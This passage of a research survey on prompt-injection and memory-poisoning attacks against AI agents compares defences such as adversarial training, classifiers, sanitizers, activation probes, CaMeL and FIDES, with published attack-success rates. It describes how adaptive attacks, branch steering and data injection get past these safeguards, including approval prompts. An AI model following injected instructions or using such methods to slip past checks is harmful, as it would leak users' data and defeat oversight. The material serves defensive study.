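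*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a study of persistent memory, provides the most closely matched pair of frameworks. It tested agents that condense past experiences into a short written rule and consult it when making later decisions. The attacker could write the stored rule directly, add false records, skew the situations that the records cover, affect which records the agent keeps, or change their order. Pan and colleagues built the agent first with LangChain and then with LlamaIndex, using the same six models and test cases. The table shows attack success on multiple-choice decisions, in per cent, averaged over the five methods.

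| Model | LangChain | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 52.6 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 67.3 | 65.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 84.0 | 80.9 |

Changing the framework moved these averages by 1 to 3 points, while changing the model moved them by up to 49. Results for single methods varied more, by almost 10 points in one case. The comparison between models is less exact than the one between frameworks. Pan and colleagues counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without memory and with clean memory, so the set of questions differed somewhat between models.

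Frameworks can still matter, because Pan and colleagues had changed only the software library and not the design. Both versions formed memories by the same procedure, with the same instructions and the same 120-word limit. When they changed the design so that the agent stored each experience separately and looked up the relevant ones, its answers stayed the same in all 209 cases, whatever order the experiences arrived in. With the original design in LangChain, a misleading order had succeeded in 37.1 to 95.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and none of the six models removed the flaw. False records still misled the agent on 110 of 219 questions under the new design.

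### What a new model alters and what it leaves

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests both classes of flaw in tools that websites supply through WebMCP. In the experiment, a hostile script on a page interfered with the site's tools, and an attack counted as successful if the agent called a malicious tool and data reached the attacker. When the script replaced a genuine tool with a malicious one of the same name, the attack succeeded in 82 to 100 per cent of runs with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the script instead added a tool with a misleading description, the attack succeeded in 78 per cent of runs with GPT-5.4, 62 per cent with Gemini and 38 per cent with Claude.

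Like altered tool code, the replacement needs only a correct call from the model to work. It broke the user's task in most runs, which might alert the user, whereas agents given the misleading description still completed 81 per cent of their tasks on average.

The table applies the same distinction to the flaws described so far.

| Flaw | What a new model can alter | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
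| Tool server on the internet without a needed login | Nothing | Strangers can call the tools directly |
| Faulty input handling in a local tool server | How often the agent passes on harmful input | The faulty code |
| Product component that does not check who sent a command | Very little, since the command looks like the user's own | The missing check |
| Tool code altered after approval, or a tool replaced by another | Only whether the agent manages to call the tool | The code's access, and the outdated approval |
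| Poisoned tool description | How often the agent follows it, for better or worse | The description's place in the model's input |
| Instructions in mail, files or web pages | How often the agent follows them, for better or worse | Who can write to the agent, and the routes by which data can leave |
| Manipulated memory | How often the agent forms or follows a bad rule | Notes saved under the old model, and the design of the memory |
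| Permissions broader than the task needs | How often the agent misuses them | The damage that one successful attack can do |

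## Training and filtering models to resist injected instructions

Models differ in how often they follow hidden instructions, partly because their developers have trained some more than others to ignore them. Agent developers can also add software that marks, inspects or rewrites outside text before the model acts on it. The table shows what each method works on and what it produces.

| Method | What it works on | What it produces |
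|---|---|---|
| Training | The model, using examples of injected text | A model that answers or calls tools differently |
| Marking of untrusted text | Each passage and its source | The same passage with markers around it |
| Classifier on inputs or tool results | A piece of text, sometimes with the user's request | A score, which the framework turns into a pass or a block |
| Rewriting filter | A tool result and the user's request | A cleaned version of the result |
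| Classifier on tool calls | An action the model has requested | Permission or a block |
| Probe of internal activity | Numbers inside the model after it has read its input | A probability that the input contains an injection |

### Training the model

Training on a ranking of instruction sources teaches a model which source to follow when instructions conflict. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user, and text from tools should carry no authority of its own. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a request to summarise an email containing a different instruction, and the model scores better when it follows the higher-ranked source.

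The ranking is only useful if the model can tell who wrote each piece of text, and Ye and colleagues found that models often judge this by the text's style instead of its label. The ranking also offers little protection against poisoned tool descriptions, because these are in the system prompt. A model that follows the ranking therefore has more reason to trust a stranger's tool description than the user's request.

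In adversarial training, developers insert attack instructions into the data of ordinary tasks and train the model to answer as it would have without them. StruQ, a method from 2024, does this and also reserves special markers to separate the task's instruction from its data. The weakness of this training is that the model learns only from attacks its developers thought of or could generate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent in image recognition, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images failed quickly against new manipulations. Training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks on the current model, and even then only against the kinds of attack it used.

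Preference training gives the model two answers to the same injected input. In SecAlign, one answer does the user's task and the other follows the injection, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The model learns what to avoid as well as what to produce. However, it learns from a particular collection of injections, and the difference between the two answers may be much clearer in those examples than in real email, where the user wants the agent to follow some requests.

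### Marking and filtering outside text

Developers can mark outside text, a technique called spotlighting that Microsoft used in some of its Azure DevOps tools. They can also repeat the user's request after the outside text. Both techniques require few resources and work with any model, but they only add text to the same input, and the model may still follow the injected instructions.

A classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that scores how closely a text resembles an injection. The framework blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A request to delete a file may be routine in one task and an attack in another, and a classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish the two cases. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more of the text the agent needs.

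*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests two filters that sit between the agent and its tools. The Minimizer checks what the agent is about to send to a tool and removes private information that the user's task does not require. The Sanitizer rewrites what the tool returns without the suspicious parts. Both are language models with fixed instructions, so they need no retraining and no access to the agent's internals.

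The table shows their results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks. Attack success is the share of attacked test cases in which the agent followed the injection, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| Spotlighting | 71.7 | 55.6 | 41.7 |
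| Repeating the request | 85.5 | 67.3 | 27.8 |
| Injection classifier | 41.5 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Minimizer | 70.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Sanitizer | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4 | 58.6 | 0.0 |

The classifier stopped most attacks but halved the agent's utility. On τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks, it stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks from 51.7 to 6.9 per cent, so the agent did too little to be easily misused. The Minimizer also removed information that some tasks needed. Since the Sanitizer already stopped every attack, adding the Minimizer only lowered utility.

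The Sanitizer's own effect on task performance is less certain. The drop from 83.0 to 74.1 per cent is not much larger than the margins of error. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly with the Sanitizer in place and blamed it for only two of them.

The zero in the last column depends on the attacks in the benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on AgentDojo's chat tasks, in which the attacker moved to a stronger method only when a weaker one had failed. The standard attacks never got past the Sanitizer. More deceptive text succeeded in 12.5 per cent of cases, and attacks that a language model with information about the defence revised over ten rounds raised the total to 30.0 per cent. The Sanitizer is clearly better than PromptArmor, a competing filter that failed in 75.5 per cent of cases, but its failure rate is still far from the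 "perfect security" that Bhagwatkar and colleagues report on the public benchmarks.

### Faults in the benchmarks

That claim is too strong even for the benchmarks, because attacks still succeeded in 16.3 per cent of cases on one of the four, Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the benchmark, which counted any call to the attacker's tools as a successful attack, even if the tool did something harmless.

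A larger problem with Agent Security Bench was that it added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose from all the tools, attack success fell from about 70 per cent to 9.25 per cent. An agent could also get a perfect utility score by calling every available tool, whether or not it had done the task.

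In AgentDojo, some injections replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it was supposed to pay, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the injection. Other tasks counted as failures if the agent sent an extra message alongside the correct one. After the researchers corrected these faults, the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack rose from 60.9 to 72.2 per cent. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, does not measure utility, so a defence that stops the agent from working can get a perfect score.

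These faults bias the results in different directions. Agent Security Bench made agents look more vulnerable than they were, while AgentDojo made them look less useful under attack. The weak attacks in all of these benchmarks made defences look better than they were, so no single adjustment can correct older results. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend a revised version of AgentDojo and advise against using the other two for future security tests.

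### Probes of the model's internal activity

A probe checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input, for signs of an injection. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into the probability of an injection, p = σ(w·h + b). Here h is the list of activations, the weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

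In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They recorded agents working on AgentDojo tasks. At each point where the model was about to respond, they labelled whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of whether the model then followed it. The strictest test used tasks, attacks and system prompts that were not in the probes' training data.

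On that test, the probes had AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen point with an injection scores higher than a randomly chosen point without one, so guessing would give 0.5. The results are slightly inflated because, for each model, the researchers report the layer that did best on this same test.

The probes often detected an injection even when the model followed it, which Dong and colleagues call a knowledge–action gap. They tried to close this gap by having the framework insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe gave a high score. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this reduced attack success from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent with Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 per cent to zero with Qwen3.5-27B. The warning is a better-timed reminder, but the model can still ignore it and follow the injection.

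The high AUROC scores do not show how many false alarms a probe would raise in practice. In the data for one of the models, between 16 and 25 per cent of the labelled points contained an injection, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If one tool result in 10,000 contained an injection, and a probe caught 90 per cent of injections while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of harmless results, only about one alarm in 550 would be real.

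It is still unclear whether an attacker could evade the probes. They scored 0.999 and 0.992 on two models against attacks that a language model had revised until they misled the agent, but those revisions were selected for misleading the agent, not for evading the probes. The probes also scored 1.000 and 0.956 against an attack aimed at the internal signal, but that attack was a single fixed text. An attacker who could see the probe's output and keep revising the text would be a much harder test.

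A small open model might be able to detect injections for closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot read. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on records of other models' work, and a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations detected injections about as well as probes on those models' own activations.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

A fixed set of attacks tests a defence only against those attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and try others. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. They used automated search, reinforcement learning (which rewards an attacking model for each success), methods based on the target model's internals, and a competition with more than 500 participants. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether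 a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take.

Two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model. Attacks on these two succeeded 96 to 100 per cent of the time. The table shows the automated attacks' results against the other ten, which were meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
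|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Adversarial training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text distracts a second model from a simple test | Bypassed in every case |
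| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request, and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, spotlighting and repeating the request let through as little as 1 per cent of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2 per cent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 41.7 per cent for spotlighting on the same benchmark, so even results with fixed attacks can depend heavily on the model and the attacks chosen.

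Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested each one largely as its inventors had. In the StruQ test, for example, an attack counted as successful if the model printed a particular phrase, which is much less serious than sending someone's mail to a stranger. The researchers think filtering classifiers can still stop unsophisticated attacks, although attacks also got past several filters used together.

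People did better than the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore fail against a patient person.

The study's rates don't apply directly to current commercial models. Most of the defences it tested were added to models from 2025 or earlier, such as Llama 3.3 70B for MELON and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Model Armor. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the easiest of the 13 models to attack in the Gray Swan competition. Attackers targeting the classifiers could also see each classifier's confidence score, which a commercial product might hide. The study's warning about fixed tests still applies, and Anthropic repeats it when reporting results for its own models.

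### Success after repeated attempts

An attacker who can send the mail assistant one message can usually send a hundred. Testers therefore report success after k attempts, the share of scenarios where at least one of k attempts works. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, all k would fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

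In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten, and 63.0 per cent after a hundred. With p at 0.047, the formula predicts about 38 per cent after ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99 per cent after a hundred, which is far too high.

The most likely reason is that, as in the Gray Swan competition, some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Extra attempts add little where an attacker has probably already succeeded or where success is almost impossible. All three figures are close to what would result if each attempt had a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The overall rates would then be 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 34 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred. An agent in one of the vulnerable scenarios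 would have a 54 per cent chance of failing within ten attempts.

Real scenarios would not divide so neatly, and a better attacker might succeed in those where a hundred attempts failed. Attempts that reuse the same idea would have a similar effect, because when one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. The three percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

An attacker who will accept any victim has an easier task than one who targets a single agent. If an attacker sends a message to 1,000 assistants and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of following its instructions, two will do so on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

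### Results from Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks collected in competitions. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. With no added safeguards, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Claude Opus 5. With one attempt, they succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2 per cent against Opus 5.

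OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards, so the comparison does not favour Claude in that respect.

Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Within 15 attempts, the failure rate was 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 1.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, and 9.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Opus 5's rate was 2.0 per cent on the earlier version, but the test has changed, so the increase does not show that the model became easier to mislead. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures were in tasks where the agent operates a computer through its screen. Its failure rate was 4.1 per cent on those tasks, compared with 0.3 per cent for coding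 and zero for other tools.

The conditions had also changed. Claude ran with its general misuse classifiers on but without safeguards against prompt injection. When one of these classifiers flags a request, for example as possibly helping with hacking, it can pass the request to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the results reported for the newer models therefore came from the older one.

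Both cards also include tests in which attackers developed their attacks against Claude models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 with thinking switched on. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column shows results with what Anthropic calls prompt injection probes, which check tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser tests, the probes were combined with a classifier that can block the model's tool calls, a setup called auto mode.

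| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, July card | 200 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Coding, later card | 200 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| Coding, later card, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, July card | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, later card | 200 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 |
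| Browser, July card | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Browser, later card | 10 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 browser scenarios when the model ran with its safeguards, and in 11 without them. The model itself had still improved greatly, since Claude Opus 4.8 had failed in 81 of the same scenarios. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is statistically consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent in similar scenarios. In the later browser test, Anthropic explains, testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. The zero in that test therefore does not show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who had studied it.

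Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat auto mode's two parts independently, because one checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. But their failures could still be correlated. For example, both might miss a malicious request that resembles ordinary office work. The browser results can't show whether the failures are correlated, because they give only the combined rate.

Like an architectural control, the tool-call classifier can stop an action even after the model has been misled. But it has to classify the action as dangerous or safe, so it can make mistakes like the other filters.

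#### A stronger attacker and an older model

Gray Swan trained the stronger coding attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Its success rate of 90.93 per cent against Claude Opus 5 is close to the rates Nasr and colleagues found for much weaker defences. The probes reduced the rate by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios when given 200 attempts at each.

Some of those successes were against Claude Opus 4.8, because the misuse classifiers redirected some requests from Opus 5 to the older model. In the later test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 57 per cent of the requests to Opus 5 that received a valid response. This probably explains most of the increase from 0.56 to 2.68 per cent between the two cards. No requests to Claude Sonnet 5 went to another model in this test, and its rate stayed at about 0.3 per cent.

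The effect was even clearer with Claude Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts without probes and 12.80 per cent with them. Without probes, every successful attack came from a response by Claude Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard meant to prevent misuse by users had therefore exposed those users to attacks by third parties. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

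The 2,826 requests are only weak evidence that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks. The misuse classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may have contained the most effective attacks. The stronger attacker did succeed against Opus 5 itself.

#### Why one result cannot stand for a model

The ranking of models depends on the test, so a result on one benchmark can mislead a company choosing a model for a browser agent. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it reported the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks. On the 28-scenario July version of that benchmark, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 within 15 attempts 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. But in the browser test without safeguards, they succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in 9.

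Attack success rates also vary with whether a model's thinking is switched on. Gray Swan found that some tests labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had run with thinking on. For Claude Opus 5 operating a computer without injection safeguards, the July card had reported that 0.39 per cent of attack attempts succeeded with thinking off. The corrected figure was 3.57 per cent, compared with 0.18 per cent with thinking on. Thinking therefore seems to have helped Opus 5 here, although it made the Qwen3 models easier to mislead in Wang and colleagues' study of poisoned tool descriptions.

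Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast, because the attacker was tested on the same 40 scenarios it had trained on. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what a victim's agent is doing, and repeated attempts might expose them. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93 per cent as an everyday risk. However, an attacker can buy access to the same model and agent framework and practise on a private copy, where the victim can't notice failed attempts.

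## Keeping untrusted data from choosing the agent's actions

Training and filtering make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but patient attackers still get some instructions past these defenses. Developers can instead assume that outside text will sometimes mislead any model that reads it, and build the agent framework so that a model exposed to this text doesn't choose the agent's actions.

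### A planner that never reads the mail

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's instructions and can request tool calls, but it never receives outside text. The quarantined model processes outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes work between them.

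When a user asks the mail assistant to summarise the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name and requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and displays it to the user when the privileged model requests this. Hidden instructions in the email might make the quarantined model write a false summary, but they cannot make it forward mail, because only the privileged model can do that, and it never receives the email's text.

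Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant and less pleasant to use. One mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker could also manipulate a summary to persuade the user to do something harmful, such as pasting private data into a website.

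The privileged model still has to read the tool descriptions to plan. Later designs of this kind generally assume that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so a poisoned description can mislead the planner.

### CaMeL on one request

The quarantined model's answers still end up in tool calls. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness and proposed a system called CaMeL to address it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

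If the mail assistant used CaMeL, it would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model, or planner, reads the request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
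3. When a line requires understanding text, the interpreter passes that text to the quarantined model and demands an answer in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Values derived from other values inherit their history, so Bob's address carries the label of the meeting notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

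CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", calls these labels capabilities. This use is looser than Hardy's, because a label describes a value but does not by itself authorise anything.

Instructions hidden in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing it before any software opened the notes. If the program has no line that forwards the inbox, nothing the quarantined model writes can make the assistant forward it. The hidden text can still corrupt the values that the existing lines use. The quarantined model might return an attacker's address instead of Bob's, or name the payroll file instead of the document he wanted.

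Different policies catch these two errors. The policy for sending mail might require confirmation for any recipient the user doesn't already know, so the user would see the attacker's address. Another policy can catch the wrong file by comparing the recipient with the file's permitted readers. Bob is not permitted to read the payroll file, so the interpreter blocks the call. If the corrupted name belongs to another document that Bob may read, both checks pass and Bob gets the wrong document, which is a nuisance but gives an outsider very little.

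The design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the planner sees the user's request but none of the mail. The quarantined model's task is easier, so that model can be smaller and could run on the user's own computer.

Fixing the plan in advance stops many attacks before any policy applies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the 144 pairings of user task and injection in the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark. In 97 of them, the attack requires an action that a reasonable plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment during a request to summarise transactions. In the other 47, the plan may already include everything the attacker needs, so only a policy can stop the attack.

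Even among the 97, two runs ended in a successful attack when the policies were switched off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner, which never read the file, had written a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, so the file's contents determined the agent's action.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s for tracking where data goes in a computer system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) set out a general version for agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. In its simplest form, each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high).

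The labels have an order, written T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. Likewise, public data may go anywhere secret data may go. When the agent derives a value z from x and y, z receives the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as both of theirs. This is called the join:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted, and a table that combines public and secret figures is secret.

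Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for most offices, so the label can instead list the people allowed to read the data. If Ana, Bob and Chen may read one file, and Bob, Chen and Dana may read another, only Bob and Chen may read text derived from both.

Language models make this tracking less precise because the framework can't reliably determine which parts of the input influenced the output. The cautious solution is to give the output the join of the labels on everything in the input, so once an untrusted email enters the input, the framework treats everything the model produces from then on as untrusted.

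Before each tool call, the framework compares these labels with a policy's limits. Suppose the decision to call a tool f has the label ℓ, and the arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The policy sets a limit π_f for the decision and a limit πᵢ for each argument. The call may run only if ℓ ⊑ π_f and every ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. The trusted-action policy allows a call only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow policy allows data to leave only if every recipient may already read it. Calls to tools that send data out need to satisfy only one of these policies. A user can deliberately send a confidential file to an outsider, but an agent that has read a stranger's email can send the file only to people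 who already have access. The permitted-flow policy limits the damage from an attack but does not prevent one, since a misled agent could still send an embarrassing message to a permitted recipient.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, applies these labels to a planner that chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. After each tool call, FIDES compares the result's labels with those of the planner's current input. If adding the result would make the input less trusted, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise, the planner sees the result. The planner might therefore see a message's authenticated sender but not its text.

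FIDES suits the earlier request about Thursday's meeting with Dana. The planner uses a quarantined model to check whether she has confirmed and restricts the answer to yes or no. Hidden text in her message could change the answer, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text. CaMeL can handle the same request by writing a branch for each answer in advance.

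The FIDES planner can also open a variable and read the full email. The planner's input then becomes untrusted, and the framework blocks any later action that requires a trusted decision.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. Adding labels and policy checks to the ordinary agent also reduced its successful injections to zero. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables help the agent complete more tasks under them. With the checks off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES because the planner could open untrusted variables and continue.

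The zeros depend on two choices. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company would have to predict which fields an attacker could write to. They also excluded some successes that AgentDojo had counted, including attacks that altered a text but not the agent's actions. Someone who relies on the altered text might reasonably count those attacks as harmful.

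The table shows results without attacks, all in per cent. The second column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads, and the other columns give the share of tasks completed.

| Task group | Steps depend on data | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
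| Banking | 43.8 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 42.9 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average across the four groups, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's with checks, but 34 points lower than the ordinary agent's without them. Travel is the exception because the policies allow many of its tools even after the agent has read untrusted text. The checks therefore didn't lower the ordinary agent's completion rate there, while GPT-4o's mistakes with variables lowered FIDES's.

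### Information that escapes through the agent's choices

Labels follow data that a program copies or transforms, but information can also leak through the program's actions. Suppose the mail assistant sends Bob a reminder only if the user's bank balance is below a certain amount. Even if the message doesn't mention the balance, Bob learns something about it from the message's arrival. This is an implicit flow, in which a secret affects an action that someone else can observe.

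FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves directly from one place to another but not implicit flows. Costa and colleagues argue that a stronger guarantee would essentially forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. CaMeL's strict mode does track implicit flows, so an action inside a condition inherits the condition's label.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a program skips a branch, values that the branch would have changed keep their old labels, even though seeing them unchanged can reveal that the branch was skipped. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter, where it tracks nothing, so the pattern of failures can gradually reveal a secret.

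LLMbda is a small programming language designed to close such gaps by having every operation pass on labels. Its designers proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, that data an observer is not allowed to see cannot affect what that observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the language model, so it applies to every program the model writes. The guarantee still relies on developers to label the sources correctly and attach a policy to each sensitive tool, and it weakens wherever a program deliberately relabels untrusted data as trusted.

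Outside text can also influence which planned branch an agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, where they adapt CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the program without seeing the screen, and a quarantined model reports what the screen shows. If an advertisement resembles a cookie notice, the agent may follow the branch for closing cookie notices and click the advertisement.

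Policies are much less useful for agents that work by clicking on a screen. A policy can set rules for sending email because that action has a clear meaning, but a click can do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check. Both methods depend on recognising a deception, so they can fail as other filters do.

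### Corrupted data

CaMeL's policies matter most when an attacker corrupts the data that the user's task depends on without changing the task itself. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks in which a model mistakes an outsider's text for data that a trusted service supplied, such as the name of a comment's author. The model fails to distinguish the fields in a tool result that the service fills in from those that anyone can write to. Because the text contains no instructions, training a model to ignore outside instructions doesn't address these attacks.

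The researchers demonstrated such attacks on three web agents, including Claude in Chrome, and on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports. The coding agents asked the user for approval before acting, but the explanation they showed was based on the corrupted data and made the action look safe.

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues reported tests of 108 of these attacks on an extended version of AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2. The older kind of attack, which injects instructions, succeeded in 0.2 per cent of 935 attempts on the undefended agent. The table shows the share of the 108 data attacks that succeeded.

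| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL, separation of the two models only | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal tracking with policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking with policies | 0% |

Separating the models halved the success rate. The remaining attacks misled the quarantined model into extracting a wrong value, which the plan then used.

Normal tracking seems to have added almost nothing, since the difference between 23.1 and 25.0 per cent is only two attacks (25 versus 27). This was due to a programming error. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software dropped the label, so the policies treated the value as trusted. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1 per cent therefore can't show how well normal tracking would work if the software kept the labels.

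Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent when undefended. A corrected normal mode might stop many of the same attacks while letting the agent complete more ordinary tasks, but the study did not test one.

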